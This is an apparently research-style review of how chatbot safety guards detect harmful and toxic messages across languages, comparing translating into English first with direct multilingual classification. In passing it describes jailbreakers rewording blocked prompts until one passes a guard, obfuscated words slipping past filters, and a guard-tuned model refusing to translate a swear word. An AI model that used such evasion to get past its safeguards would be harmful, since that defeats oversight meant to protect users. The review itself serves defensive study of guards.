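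Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines for toxicity, both in the original and in machine translation into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove about ten times as many of these tweets in the original German as in translation. To check whether the translator had softened the insults, they repeated the test with Italian tweets, whose scores hardly changed. The translator could still have softened German in particular, but German Wikipedia summaries, which contain few insults to soften, also scored higher than English ones.

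*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 42% of these sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. It missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. It ranked messages poorly in both languages, with AUCs of 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so calibration largely determined whether each language had more false alarms or more missed hate.

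### Merging search results across languages

Retrieval researchers ran into this problem when they searched several languages at once. The simplest method is to search each language separately and sort all the results by score. But BM25 gives rare words more weight, so a query word that is rare in the German collection and common in the French one pushes German documents up the list, whether or not they are more relevant.

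Yang, Jänich and colleagues (2024), in *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval*, compared translating the queries and merging the result lists with translating all the documents into English and searching them together. On German, Spanish, French and English news, nDCG@20 was 0.473 for the merged lists and 0.636 for the translated documents. Some of the gap may come from translating queries instead of documents, but the merged scores were also not comparable with one another.

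Translating documents into a common language reduces the differences in how relevant documents in different languages are scored, but does not remove them. Lawrie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Approaches to Multilingual Information Retrieval*, found such differences on some queries with every method they tried, including translating everything into English. An English-trained model searching the original documents did worst, giving significantly different scores on 15% to 30% of queries, depending on the language pair. No other method exceeded 12%. More recent models have similar biases. *SHIFT* (2026) finds that leading multilingual dense retrievers strongly favour documents in the query's language, and *All Languages Matter* (2026) finds that models for reordering results favour English as well.

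Search engines can avoid comparing scores. They can take one result from each language in turn, which *Learning to Translate for Multilingual Question Answering* (2016) calls alternate merging. They can also use ranks, as *MTRACE* (2025) does by adding up 1/(60 + rank) for each document across several lists. A guard can't use either method because it has only one message and nothing to rank it against.

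The nearest equivalent is to compare the message's score with the scores of known harmless messages in the same language. If the guard flags only messages that score higher than 99% of those harmless messages, its false positive rate will be about 1% in every language, even if the scale of the scores varies by language. Recall may still differ between languages.

A few labelled examples can correct a badly misplaced threshold for flagging harm. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a harmfulness score from the internal values of three language models. The score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in Swahili, Yoruba and four other low-resource languages, but harmful prompts scored lower there than in languages with more data. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples each of harmful and harmless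 prompts often improved detection.

Showing that the error rate is low takes far more data. To be 95% sure that a guard flags fewer than 1% of harmless messages in a language, an operator needs to test about 300 harmless messages in that language and get no false alarms. Using a separate threshold for each language also requires language identification, which direct classification otherwise avoids. A message that mixes languages has no obvious threshold.

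Translation offers another solution, because every message then goes through the same English classifier. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested translation in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, using three commercial classifiers that sorted voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. Software acted on a classification only if its probability was at least 0.9. One classifier correctly identified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively.

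When a classifier labelled a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often. Translating first cut the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Yao and colleagues also fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate. English requests still passed 17 to 19 points more often than the average for other languages, and translation reduced that gap to between 7 and 14 points. Sorting requests is easier than detecting harm, and translation may soften a threat, whereas it wouldn't soften a question about the time. Still, the results suggest that translation can make a single threshold fairer.

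A simple way to check a guard is to give it the same prompts in two languages. *MrGuard* (2025) measures how often the labels agree. A guard that misses a threat in both languages also counts as consistent, so agreement should be reported with error rates.

### Topic, intent and tone

Search depends mainly on topic. For the most common kind of MATERIAL query, a document was relevant if it contained a translation of every phrase in the query. A history of poisoning and a request for a poison recipe both match "poison", but a guard should allow the history and block the request.

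Sometimes the words of a message aren't enough to show whether it is harmful, even in the original language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. The message is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise and alarming from an unknown adult. A guard would need the rest of the conversation, and probably some information about the sender, to tell the two apart.

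Direct classification keeps the original wording, but the classifier may still misjudge it. The same paper tested how well five detectors separate implicit hate from harmless sentences that resemble hate in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 detector-language pairs, the detector did reliably worse than individual native speakers. The sentences came from templates, and three of the detectors were guard models built to judge requests to chatbots, so these results may not predict performance on ordinary chat.

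Developers can train a guard model to recognise intent directly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on pairs of prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but opposite intent. Over seven benchmarks, its smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. A guard like this relies on small differences in wording, which a crude translator can erase. *Translate, then Detect* points out that even an accurate translation can lose the offence, because slurs and taboos often have no English equivalent. People in different cultures may also disagree about whether a message is toxic.

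### Short messages and uncooperative authors

Long documents tolerate errors better than short ones, and a formula from Agarwal and colleagues shows by how much. They calculate the probability that a document matches a phrase from the probabilities *p*ᵢ that each of its sentences does:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If three sentences mention the subject and the system has a 60% chance of recognising it in each, the document has a 94% chance of matching, compared with 60% for a one-sentence message. A long prompt is no more likely to be caught if it contains the harmful request only once. Scoring each sentence separately would help a guard find that request, but every sentence scored is another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 2% per sentence, a harmless message of 20 sentences has a 33% chance of triggering at least one.

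Short texts also cause problems for direct methods. In Lawrie, Yang and colleagues' experiments, a multilingual model split "euthanasia" into *eu*, *thana* and *sia*, and the short query had too little context for the model to match the word across languages. Keyword search over translated documents did better.

In document retrieval, searchers and authors usually both want the search to succeed, and a searcher who finds nothing can reword the query. Someone attempting a jailbreak can also reword a blocked prompt, and needs only one version to get through. If a guard catches 70% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets past it is 97%. At 77%, the chance is still 93%. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator can suspend the account, but a modest lead in average recall may make little difference against a persistent attacker.

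### What each mistake costs

An irrelevant search result wastes a few seconds, but if a guard misses a harmful request, the chatbot may answer it. If the guard wrongly blocks a user, such as someone asking how to support a suicidal friend, that person may lose access to help.

The rate of false alarms or the rate of missed harm can mislead when considered alone. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a word-list filter wrongly flagged none of the harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin script. It also missed all of the implicit hate, because the Hindi words on its list were in a different script.

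MATERIAL combined the two errors in one formula:

value = 1 − (miss rate + β × false positive rate)

The weight β on false alarms was 40. A system that missed 10% of relevant documents and wrongly returned 0.2% of the others would score 1 − (0.10 + 40 × 0.002), or 0.82. For a guard, β should depend on how rare harm is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and the operator considers one missed harm as bad as 25 wrongly blocked messages. There are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so β is 999/25, or about 40.

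### When translating first catches more

Translating first helps if the English classifier's advantage outweighs the signs of harm lost in translation. Let *s* be the share of harmful messages still recognisable as harmful after translation. The English classifier catches a share *r*_E of those and a share *r*₀ of the rest, perhaps because another word looks suspicious. Translating and then classifying therefore has a recall of *s* × *r*_E + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀.

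If the direct classifier's recall is *r*_D and both methods have the same false positive rate, translating first wins when

*s* × *r*_E + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀ > *r*_D

Provided that *r*_E is greater than *r*₀, solving for *s* gives the break-even condition:

*s* > (*r*_D − *r*₀) / (*r*_E − *r*₀)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *r*_E is 0.90, *r*₀ is 0.02 and *r*_D is 0.70. Break-even is 0.68/0.88, or about 0.77, so translation can obscure the harm in up to about 23% of harmful messages before translating first loses its advantage. If *s* is 0.85, translating first catches 7,650 of 10,000 harmful messages through recognisable translations and 30 of the rest, for a total of 7,680. The direct classifier catches 7,000. If *s* is 0.70, translating first catches only 6,360.

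The better the direct classifier is, the less room there is for translation errors:

| Direct classifier's recall | Share that must stay recognisable |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 |

To measure *s*, people have to read the translations and judge whether the harm is still recognisable. *r*_E should also be measured on translated messages, because a classifier's recall on text written in English may overstate it. All four numbers can vary by language and type of harm, so translating first might work better than classifying directly for weapons instructions but worse for harassment in the same language.

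Translation can also add false alarms. The Portuguese word *rapariga* means "girl" in Portugal but can mean "prostitute" in Brazil, so a translator that assumes the wrong country can turn a harmless sentence into an insult. Suppose translation raises the false positive rate from 5% to 6%, and 10,000 of 10 million messages are harmful. With *s* at 0.85, translation catches 680 more harmful messages but wrongly flags 99,900 more harmless ones, or about 147 for each additional harmful message caught.

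When the false positive rates differ, translating first is worthwhile only if its gain in recall exceeds β times the rise in the false positive rate. The gain here is 0.068, so with β at 40, a rise of more than 0.17 percentage points outweighs it.

The operator could instead raise the English classifier's threshold until the false positive rate returns to 5%. If that lowered *r*_E to 0.80 and *r*₀ to 0.01, translating first would catch 6,815 harmful messages, fewer than the direct classifier. Break-even would rise to about 0.87.

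### Revised predictions

Translation should still help weak multilingual models more than strong ones, since that finding doesn't depend on how the scores are used. But AUC may understate the benefit of translation for an operator who uses one threshold for every language. A test could compare translating first and classifying directly, initially with a single threshold and then with one per language. If translation's lead shrinks in the second comparison, some of that lead came from calibration.

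Combining translated and original text should still help, because the two methods make different mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues' system combined several translators, word-alignment tables and a shared embedding space, and beat two other teams in five of six MATERIAL tests, though they don't report how much the combination contributed. A simple average will probably work less well for a guard than for a search engine. If the original scores 0.80 and a bad translation scores 0.05, the mean is 0.43, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Combining the scores should help more if both are calibrated first.

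Translate-train and translate-then-classify perform almost equally in retrieval, but they should differ more in harm detection. They may perform alike on ordinary messages, but translate-train should do better when people hide their meaning, because its classifier reads the original message and disguised wording can't cause a translation error.

Translation should still affect short messages the most. Direct classification won't necessarily work better on them, since it also has little context to use. Longer messages should be less affected by translation only if they express the harm more than once.

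Search engines tolerate crude translation, and of the findings from retrieval, this is the most likely to reverse in harm detection. Crude translation should greatly lower a guard model's recall on threats and harassment, where the harm depends on tone and on who does what to whom. It should lower recall less on requests for weapons or drugs, where a few nouns often reveal the danger.

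## When does translating into English first detect more?

Translating first usually detects more than a direct classifier that never trained on similar text, and about as much as one that did. The main evidence comes from *Translate, then Detect*, in which Samuel Bell, Eduardo Sánchez and colleagues compared the two methods on toxic comments in 17 languages.

### Toxic comments in 17 languages

Bell and colleagues chose ten datasets containing only texts that people had written and labelled. The samples range from 500 texts in Hebrew to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese, and their sources include social media and Wikipedia discussion pages. People wrote these texts for other people, not for a chatbot, so the results probably apply better to harassment than to requests for bomb-making instructions.

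Five systems translated the texts into English: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, a version of Llama that the team fine-tuned for translation, and NLLB, a dedicated translation model. The team scored texts with eight open classifiers, four of which can read English. For each language, they compared the best AUC from translating first with the best from classifying directly.

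Some direct classifiers were trained on a different part of the same dataset used for the test, so their training data shared the test's language, source and annotators' standard for toxicity. The table separates these from classifiers trained on other data. A dash means the team reports no such classifier.

| Language | Direct, other data | Direct, matching data | Translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
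| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
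| Tamil | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation beat the classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It beat those trained on matching data in only three of seven (Amharic, Turkish and German), though their scores were equal to two decimal places in French and Italian.

In six languages, both methods had an AUC below 0.5, worse than guessing. Chance can't explain this, at least in Malayalam, where the direct classifier scored 0.38 on 5,170 comments. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset of comments in Indian languages, and Bell and colleagues don't explain the low scores. The labels may have been swapped, so that "toxic" meant "harmless". If so, the true AUC would be 1 minus the published one, which would reverse the comparison between the methods. Translation would have done worse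 than direct classification in Malayalam, Telugu, Kannada and Tamil, and better in Hindi.

The main result holds without these languages. In the ten other languages where the team compared translation with classifiers trained on other data, translation did better in nine and raised the average AUC from 0.75 to about 0.85.

### More chances to win

Bell and colleagues chose the best pipeline for each language by its score on the test data. Translation had far more pipelines to choose from, because five translators and four English classifiers make 20 combinations. In at least nine of the 16 languages, the only direct classifier that supported the language and was trained on other data was a small multilingual model based on DistilBERT. This model was also the best direct classifier of that kind in 13 of the 16 languages, so most of translation's wins were over one small model.

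Luck alone would give translation only a small advantage. In a test of 5,000 messages, half of them toxic, an AUC of about 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.005. Picking the best of 20 equally good pipelines would inflate the score by about 0.01, a tenth of the average gain.

A bigger problem is that an operator with no labelled Thai messages can't tell which of 20 pipelines works best in Thai. An operator who chose GPT-4o as the translator on reputation would usually have been right, because it was the best translator in nine of the 11 languages where at least one method beat chance. The best classifier was harder to guess because it varied more from language to language.

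The team also ran a check that partly addresses this objection. They used the DistilBERT classifier for every translation, so translation no longer benefited from a choice of classifiers, and translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages. However, they still used the best translator for each language, again chosen on the test data.

The Ukrainian gain is one of the two largest, but the table gives no score for a direct classifier trained on matching data. One of the eight classifiers supports Ukrainian and was trained on TextDetox 2024, the collection that supplied the Ukrainian test. Including its score might have made the gain look much smaller.

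### Matching data and translated data

A classifier trained on other data may fail because it handles the language badly, or because it learned from a different kind of text with a different definition of toxicity. The 13 wins don't show which cause is responsible. In Turkish, the best direct classifier scored 0.94 when trained on matching data and 0.75 when it wasn't. That difference is much larger than any between translation and direct classifiers trained on matching data.

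More recent models also depend heavily on training data that matches the test data. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on hate speech in one language at a time and tested each version in 14 languages without translation. The version trained on English had F1 scores, out of 100, of 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German. The versions trained on those languages scored 94, 90 and 90 in their own languages. Each language had its own dataset, so here too the gaps could reflect differences between datasets as well as between languages.

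Training on several related languages worked even better. Bokaei and colleagues pooled the English, French, Spanish and German data, which raised the Spanish score from 90 to 96. Pooling all 14 languages was less reliable, raising the Spanish score to 95 but lowering the Persian score from 80 to 64.

Translation may have done well against matching classifiers partly because the English classifier also had suitable training data. The French, Italian, Spanish and Turkish tests come from a multilingual version of Jigsaw, a set of labelled comments. In all four languages, the best pipeline used toxic-bert, an English classifier trained on the English Jigsaw data. Translation probably let that classifier apply what it had learned to similar comments in other languages. An English classifier trained on different data might have gained less from translation.

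An operator with labelled English data can also translate it into the target language and train a classifier on the translations. Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation*, translated the English Jigsaw comments into Finnish for less than $100. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual model, on either the English comments or the Finnish translations, and tested it on comments translated into Finnish. Its F1 was 0.57 with English training data and 0.65 with Finnish. A Finnish-only model trained on the translations reached 0.66, so most of the gain came from the translated data rather than the choice of model.

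The Finnish model also did better on text that people had written in Finnish. On 2,260 comments from a Finnish discussion forum, it had an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.45 for XLM-R trained on English. Eskelinen and colleagues had deliberately included many borderline comments, which probably lowered both scores.

This is translate-train, so it doesn't show whether translating each message at run time would have worked as well. Researchers used both methods before multilingual encoders became common around 2019. In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues found that translating at run time could compete with translate-train if the translation was good enough. They tested general classification tasks, where mistranslating an insult matters less than it does when detecting harmful content.

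None of the classifiers in *Translate, then Detect* were trained on translated data, so the study doesn't compare translating first with translate-train, the method behind many multilingual guard models. This could also have hurt the results for translating first, because an English classifier trained on machine-translated English might handle translationese better. Bell and colleagues recommend translating first when an operator has no suitable data for training a classifier, especially in languages that translate well. Their results support this advice, but an operator who can translate a training set could also use translate-train, which they didn't test.

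### Do better-resourced languages gain more?

To see where translation helps most, the team also scored every translation with toxic-bert and every original with the multilingual DistilBERT classifier, and measured translation's gain as the first AUC minus the second. To estimate how much text each language has, they counted its documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages. The counts range from 280,355 in Amharic to 605 million in Russian. With each of four translators, the gain was larger in languages with more documents. It was also larger in languages with better translations, as estimated by a model that rates translations without a human version to compare them with.

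This makes sense if translators improve faster than direct classifiers as a language's resources grow. A better translator keeps more harmful messages recognisable, which raises *s* in the break-even formula. The same English classifier is used for every language, and English toxicity detectors are comparatively mature, as Dan and colleagues point out. More text should also help the direct classifier understand a language, but this classifier was small and still had to transfer what it had learned about toxicity from one language to another.

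If the pattern is real, translating first would help most in languages that already have good tools. Bell and colleagues warn that translating first could widen the gap between languages.

The evidence for the resource pattern is weak, though. It covers 12 languages, and the six with the least web text are the six in which neither method beat chance. Five of those six share one dataset, so the pattern may partly reflect that dataset. Among the other six, the best pipelines' gains over direct classifiers trained on other data did not rise steadily with the amount of web text. In order of increasing web text, the gains were 0.10 in Thai, 0.21 in Ukrainian, −0.03 in Arabic, 0.10 in Portuguese, 0.15 in German and 0.09 in Russian.

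Amharic doesn't fit the pattern either. It has the least web text of the 17 languages, but its AUC after translation, 0.99, is the highest in the study. The team left it out of the resource comparison. The score is questionable because the translator was the small Llama model, yet the AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier trained on matching data.

The link with translation quality is more believable because it has a clear mechanism and its data include only one of the six problem languages. But it is based on only seven languages, and their datasets define toxicity differently.

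### Comparison with a language-model judge

Another result from the study seems to contradict the resource pattern. Bell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label each comment "toxic" or "not toxic", without giving it any labelled examples. Overall, the model did only slightly better with translations than with the originals, but in low-resource languages translation helped in six of seven cases.

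The two results are compatible because they compare translation with different direct methods. Translation's gain can be large just because the direct method is very bad. Suppose, with invented scores, that translation scores 0.62 in a low-resource language and 0.85 in a high-resource one. If the multilingual classifier scores 0.60 and 0.75, translation's gain rises from 0.02 in the low-resource language to 0.10 in the high-resource one. If the judge scores 0.50 and 0.84, the gain falls from 0.12 to 0.01. Llama handles major languages fairly well and minor ones badly, so it benefits most from translation in the minor ones.

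Toxic-bert, given the same translations, also beat the judge in six of the seven low-resource languages. This result is less convincing because the judge produces only a label, so the team had to compare accuracy instead of AUC. If 80% of comments are harmless, a classifier that never flags anything is 80% accurate. The seven languages are presumably those with the least web text, which would include all six where AUC fell below 0.5. In those six, a classifier could be more accurate than the judge and still be bad at finding toxic comments.

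Llama 3.1 8B was released in 2024 and was small even then, so its results are a poor guide to how well the best current models judge messages in Kannada or Amharic.

### X-Guard, a translating guard for chatbots

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a chatbot guard that translates first and covers 132 languages. A router identifies the language of each message and sends English directly to an evaluator. Other messages first go through a translator, which the researchers made by further training mBART-50, a model from 2020. The evaluator, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, writes a short assessment of the English text, then a label, then any categories of harm.

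A jury of five existing models and moderation tools labelled the evaluator's training data. A text counted as unsafe if at least two of the five labelled it unsafe. Upadhayay and Behzadan first trained the evaluator on about 100,000 examples that included the jury's reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct label, a penalty of 0.25 for a wrong one, and further rewards for correct categories and formatting.

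The test of X-Guard used 500 replies from a language model without safety training, in English and machine-translated into the other languages. The false positive rates here are calculated from the published recall on safe replies.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.20% | 70.38% |
| Recall on unsafe replies | 96% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 23% |

The replies and the evaluator were the same in both tests, so almost all of the 27-point fall in accuracy must come from language identification and translation. Some of that loss occurred before the text reached X-Guard, when Google's translator turned the English replies into other languages. A message written in Hausa would need only one translation, but it might be harder to translate.

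The break-even formula can roughly estimate how often translation obscured the harm. Suppose the evaluator catches 96% of unsafe replies that are still recognisable, and flags the rest at the same 23% rate as harmless replies. If recall is 65%, the recognisable share *s* is (0.65 − 0.23) / (0.96 − 0.23), or about 0.58. Under those assumptions, translation obscured the harm in about four out of ten unsafe replies.

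Upadhayay and Behzadan compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, a direct classifier from Meta, in eight languages that Llama Guard supports. The table gives accuracy for the eight-billion-parameter version, which is about twice the size of X-Guard. A one-billion-parameter version was between 48% and 54% accurate, close to chance.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.20% | 92.40% |
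| Hindi | 84.97% | 72.80% |
| German | 82.77% | 79.00% |
| Portuguese | 81.56% | 80.20% |
| Thai | 80.96% | 75.00% |
| Italian | 73.09% | 80.40% |
| Spanish | 70.80% | 80.60% |
| French | 70.40% | 87.20% |

X-Guard did better in four of the seven non-English languages, but its average over the seven was slightly lower, at 77.8% against 79.3%. It led by almost five points in English, so translation more than cancelled out the advantage of its English evaluator. That advantage was probably inflated, because the evaluator had trained on similar replies labelled by the same kind of jury.

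X-Guard scores lowest in French and Spanish, which have plenty of text and usually translate well. It does much better in Hindi and Thai. This reverses the pattern in *Translate, then Detect* and suggests a fault in X-Guard's translator. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They suspect that extending a model built for about 50 languages to 132, with limited training data, made it worse in all of them. A stronger translator might therefore change the French and Spanish results, even with the same evaluator.

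Llama Guard 3 is also a fairly weak baseline. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that on two multilingual test sets, Llama Guard 3's recall was 0.57 and 0.64 for chatbot replies, and 0.58 and 0.29 for the corresponding prompts. Its precision was at least 0.95 throughout, so few of its flags were false alarms, but it missed 36% to 71% of the harmful content. A comparison at equal false positive rates would be fairer to both guards.

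### Current translators and guards

No 2026 study appears to have compared the two methods on chatbot prompts and replies using current translators and guard models. Translators and classifiers have both improved since Bell and colleagues ran their tests. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes machine translation for 1,600 languages and OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier that covers as many. An operator can now try either method in hundreds of languages that had no tools for it before, with little evidence about which works better.

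The comparison wouldn't be hard to run. *PL-Guard* (2025) describes a Polish safety test that its makers also machine-translated into English to test their guards in another language. The related *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) measures how inconsistently language models detect hate speech across scripts and includes a score for what they miss in Urdu, but it doesn't cover requests to a chatbot.

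One recent study suggests how much translation could help. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. They translated the user's request into up to five languages and left everything else in English, including the action and the correct label. They call translating the request back into English an untested remedy. But a perfect translator would restore the original request, so the gap between a guard's English and non-English results is roughly the most that translation could recover.

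That difference is useful for some small guards. Nemotron Nano (9 billion parameters) caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic rather than English, and 4.5 points fewer when it was in French. Some mid-sized guards instead raised more false alarms. Nemotron 3.5 (30 billion parameters) kept its recall in Amharic but wrongly blocked 5 points more harmless actions, and translation might reduce those errors.

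The strongest guards lost little or no accuracy when requests weren't in English, so translating first could recover almost nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash's error rates did not change in any of the five languages, and Claude Sonnet 5's did not change significantly in German, French or Turkish, the three languages in which Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested it. However, Gemini gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so it was judging the action from the rest of the record, which was in English. A guard on an ordinary chatbot often has only the user's message to judge, so it would have to understand a message written in Amharic, for example.

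## What does translation do to harmful text?

A translator can make a harmful message look harmless in English, or a harmless one look harmful. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes a Meta translation system, quotes a taxonomy by Khetam Al Sharou and Lucia Specia that lists how this happens. A translation can introduce toxicity, delete it, turn a toxic word into a different word, or leave the word untranslated. Chatbots used as translators also sometimes refuse to translate.

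### Five kinds of error

Kobellarz and Silva give mild examples of most of these errors in *Should We Translate?* (2022). They machine-translated Brazilian readers' comments on political news into English and used Perspective to score both versions for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some translations soften or drop the harm. In one comment, the writer calls another reader a drunk and demands his address. The Portuguese *seu bebado* means "you drunk", but *seu* can also mean "your", and the translation reads "your drunk". The insult almost disappears, though the demand for the address remains. The comment's score fell from 0.861 to 0.547.

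Translators also translate slang and euphemism literally. The same commenter boasts that he isn't *macho* only on the internet, meaning he would be just as tough in person. The translator rendered this as "I'm not male only on the net", which no longer sounds like part of a threat. Slang can confuse a classifier even when the message is in English. In an example from Upadhayay and Behzadan, the X-Guard evaluator gives "beach" as a possible reading of the last word in "bomb that beeyach", but still labels the phrase unsafe because of "bomb".

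Some words stay untranslated, often because the writer disguised them to get past a filter. One commenter wrote *M.4LD.Y.T.A.* for *maldita* ("cursed"), and *LU-LA-DRÃO*, a pun on the politician Lula's name and *ladrão* ("thief"). The translator copied both into the English unchanged, and Perspective's score fell from 0.676 for the Portuguese to 0.243 for the English. Its Portuguese model had apparently detected at least some of the disguised words.

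Translation can also add harm. A comment praising a candidate's performance in a debate used *goleada*, a football term for a big win. The translator rendered it as "rout", and the comment's score rose from 0.082 to 0.245. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer example from translation out of English, in which "I'm a gangly child" became a Catalan sentence that calls the child a bastard.

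Finally, the translator may output a refusal instead of a translation. In an example from *Safety Tax* (2025), a model with extra refusal training refuses to translate a swear word into Spanish and offers to suggest more respectful language. An English classifier would probably score that polite reply as harmless, so the guard would let the original message through.

### Scores before and after translation

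Kobellarz and Silva collected nearly 129,000 comments from two Brazilian news sites during the 2018 presidential election. Translation lowered the comments' scores on all six Perspective measures they used, including insults and threats, and the scores of the most toxic comments fell the most. They concluded that translation artificially reduces toxicity and recommended keeping comments in the original language where possible.

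Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect translator. Some comments have very high Portuguese scores because the classifier overestimated their toxicity, and these will usually score lower on a second measurement. This can't explain why scores fell overall, but Perspective might score Portuguese more harshly than English, which could. To check, Kobellarz and Silva compared toxic comments originally written in each language, then did the same with neutral ones, and found similar scores across the two languages. However, the toxic Portuguese comments were tweets and the English ones came from Wikipedia, and extreme examples reveal little about how the classifier scores ordinary rudeness.

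Their human check gives a better idea of how much harm the translations lost. Three volunteers read original comments and chose which of two scores fitted better, without knowing which score came from the translation. On 100 random comments, the Portuguese score won 57.7% of the votes. On 100 comments drawn from those with the largest gaps between the two scores, it won only 53.3%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If the large gaps had mostly reflected lost harm, the volunteers should have clearly preferred the Portuguese scores. One comment called political favouritism "the cancer of Brazil". Its score fell from 0.805 to 0.357 although the translation was correct, and all three volunteers preferred the lower score. The volunteers often disagreed, so this evidence is also weak.

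In *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, Roy, Suresh and colleagues ran a similar test on Wikipedia discussion comments that people had already labelled. They translated the comments with Google's translator and compared Perspective's output before and after translation.

| Language | Recall, original | Precision, original | Same verdict after translation | Original flags that survived translation |
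|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 54.5% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| Spanish | 56.4% | 92.3% | 85.5% | 89.7% |
| French | 48.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| Russian | 37.8% | 92.0% | 81.5% | 86.9% |
| Portuguese | 98.5% | 34.2% | 61.4% | 39.7% |

Translation changed the label of 38.4% of all Portuguese comments from toxic to non-toxic. Two-thirds of the original Portuguese flags were false alarms, which made up about 42% of all comments when calculated from the published rates. Translation may therefore have removed mostly false alarms and very little real toxicity.

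Perspective passed 3,296 comments in Russian but flagged 636 of them after translation into English. Roy and colleagues describe these as comments that effectively became toxic. But the Russian classifier had missed 62% of the comments that people labelled toxic, which implies that roughly 750 of the 3,296 were already toxic. Many of the 636 may therefore be harmful comments that only the English classifier caught.

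Both studies compare a Portuguese or Russian classifier's score for the original with an English classifier's score for the translation, so a difference may come from the translator or the classifiers. The same ambiguity affects Nogara and colleagues' German tweets, which scored far higher in the original than in English. Both studies also used versions of Perspective from several years ago. These numbers are of little use for estimating what a current translator loses.

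### Toxicity that the translator adds

Added toxicity is easier to measure than lost toxicity, because researchers can start with harmless sentences and look for toxic words in the translations. Costa-jussà and colleagues used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. They searched the translations for entries on the toxic word lists for 200 languages from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB.

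Depending on the language, between 0% and 5% of translations contained added toxicity, and the rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The upper limit is partly artificial, because the team excluded languages above 5%, judging their word lists to be faulty. Added toxicity had almost no correlation with general translation quality (−0.06), so an operator can't assume that the translator with the best quality score adds the least toxicity.

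The team then tried to separate mistranslations, like the gangly child, from hallucinations, where the toxic word corresponds to nothing in the source. They estimated how much each translated word depended on the source sentence rather than on the words already translated, and treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination. About 46% of toxic words were above that threshold, which suggests that many were mistranslations. So were 55% of non-toxic words, so a low contribution alone is only a weak sign of toxicity. It was more useful when combined with instability, where the translation of a word like "gangly" changed when the researchers replaced "child" with another noun. Translations with both signs were about twice as likely as average to be toxic.

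The newest measurement, in *Omnilingual MT*, covers 207 languages and replaces word lists with the OmniTOX classifier. For each translation, the team calculated

Δ = (*z*_translation − μ_translation) − (*z*_source − μ_source)

where *z* is the classifier's raw score and μ is a correction for the language's typical score. They flagged a translation if Δ exceeded a threshold for that pair of languages and the classifier gave the translation more than a 20% chance of being toxic. No system exceeded a flagging rate of 1.5%. The team calculated the thresholds from the same dataset, so a language pair with a lot of added toxicity could also have had a higher threshold.

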